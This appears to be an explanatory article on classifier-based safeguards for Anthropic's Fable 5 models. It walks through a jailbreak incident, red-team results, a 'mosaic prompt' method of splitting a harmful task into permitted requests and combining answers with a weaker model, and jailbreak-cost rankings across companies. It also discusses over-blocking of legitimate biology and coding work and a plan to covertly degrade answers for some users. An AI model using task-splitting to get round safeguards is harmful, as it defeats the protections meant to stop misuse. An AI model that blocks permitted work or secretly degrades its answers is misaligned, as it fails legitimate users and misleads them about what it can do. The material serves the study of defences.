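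Because so much depends on the classifiers, Anthropic makes them block some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says that Fable 5's was much larger than that of any earlier model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1. If it blocks everything above 0.5, it misses 1% of harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 might reduce the harmful requests it misses to 0.1% but increase the harmless ones it blocks to 3%.

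The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because an attacker who slightly misleads the classifier may reach only the harmless tasks just inside the boundary.

Anthropic thinks this is what happened in June. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was right to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the comparison shows what the jailbreak added.

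By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and access returned the next day. The fix took under three weeks and did not involve retraining Fable 5. But the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### What legitimate users lose

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but their effects were very uneven. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. A journalist at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*).

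*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic reduced these switches by about 85% in August after rewriting the classifier's rules. Fable 5 could then help with topics such as symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons. It still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

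Anthropic responds by checking people as well as text. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards, and in September the company planned to add Mythos 5.1 to a similar programme for cybersecurity. This makes the models more useful to the people who most need them, but it creates extra work for applicants, and the company could approve the wrong person or someone could steal an approved account.

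Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk tasks that security professionals perform every day, such as developing exploits. They are meant to allow benign work. The fourth group, between benign and high-risk, consists of low-risk tasks that mostly help defenders, and the classifiers block a large share of these as part of the safety margin. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5.

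Users can at least see these blocks. Anthropic first planned to lower the quality of Fable 5's answers to users who seemed to be developing advanced language models, without telling them. After researchers objected, it openly switched those users to Opus 4.8 instead. A hidden safeguard may be harder for an attacker to study, but honest users can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability.

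### Splitting a task into permitted pieces

Three outside organisations attacked Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards before its release. The security company 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on many kinds of jailbreak. The attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones, and produced no working exploits in a separate set of 24 scenarios.

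Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real aim, but Trajectory Labs made progress in ten sessions by splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, most of them defensive or educational. In four of those sessions, it eventually obtained an exploit by using a second, less capable model for the critical steps.

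An attacker can get past both refusal training and filters by splitting a harmful request into pieces and combining the answers elsewhere. Both safeguards can assess only the text they receive, and no single piece contains the harm. Monitoring the whole conversation doesn't help when the pieces come from separate conversations. Glukhov and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and called the pieces mosaic prompts.

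Refusing requests for the pieces too would mostly turn away people with good reasons for asking. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask how a common type of software flaw works is planning an attack. Refusing them all would turn away 9,999 honest people for each attacker, and the attacker could still find the explanation in a textbook. Better classifiers can't remove this problem, because an attacker and a student may send identical requests.

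To split a task, an attacker must know enough about it to divide it and combine the results, and many attackers hope to get that expertise from the model. If the hardest step is plainly harmful by itself, splitting up the rest doesn't provide it. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced results like Trajectory Labs' without Fable 5.1, but it reports no test of this. Companies can also review an account's activity for suspicious combinations of requests, though someone who spreads the work over several accounts or several companies' models would be much harder to detect.

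### Comparing whole systems

An attacker faces a system's training, classifiers and any other safeguards together. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, compared four companies' complete systems in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). Its program combined known jailbreak techniques into a wide range of attacks and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using the same program would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

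For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every subject, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. Finding an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its program would probably cost more than $14,000.

These prices measure the effort needed for one style of attack. FAR.AI held some attacks back and assumed an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI had also helped Anthropic test versions of its classifiers, so Anthropic may have fixed some of the weaknesses that FAR.AI knew how to look for. Still, a price difference of more than a hundredfold is too large to dismiss, and it matters for everyone because a criminal can choose the least protected model that is capable enough.

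The ranking can't show how much of Fable 5's strength comes from classifiers, but Franco's automated attacks got harmful help from the model most often on misinformation, which its cybersecurity and biology classifiers don't cover. The two studies used different attacks and measures of success, but together they suggest that a model can be very hard to misuse in subjects its classifiers cover and noticeably easier to misuse elsewhere.

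The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the benchmarking company introduced in December 2026, covers far more models, and *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists 56. The index combines five sets of tests into one score that rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. It focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns, so it provides little evidence of how well a model handles the dual-use requests that cause Fable's users so much trouble.

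Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models itself, without any classifiers. This is a sensible way to compare the risks, but it doesn't work well for comparing training methods because a closed model's score may also reflect its filters.

### Why developers still need training

Good classifiers, where they exist, may matter more than the assistant's own refusals. Cunningham and colleagues treat classifier strength as the main factor in how well a guarded system resists attack. But open-weight models have no such protection once someone else runs them, and neither do closed models in subjects that no classifier covers. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, are meant to catch fraud and scams only when these involve malware or something similar. Franco found white-collar crime to be among Fable 5.1's weakest categories.

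Training also determines how a model responds when the company relaxes or bypasses a classifier. Approved users of Mythos 5.1 face fewer filters, so more depends on the model's judgement. When Fable routes a request to an Opus model, that model also has to handle it safely.

Training also allows a more careful response than a classifier does, since a classifier can only stop an answer or send the request to another model. A model trained in safe completion can still give a pharmacist or a network engineer some of the help they need.

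Finally, better training leaves fewer attacks for the classifiers to stop. If training had stopped half of the attacks in Anthropic's 2025 tests instead of 14%, and the classifiers had still missed about 5% of the rest, only about 2.6% would have succeeded instead of 4.4%. A developer could keep the lower risk, or narrow the safety margin to refuse fewer honest users. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest training models to resist requests to disguise their answers, so that the classifiers can still interpret those answers.
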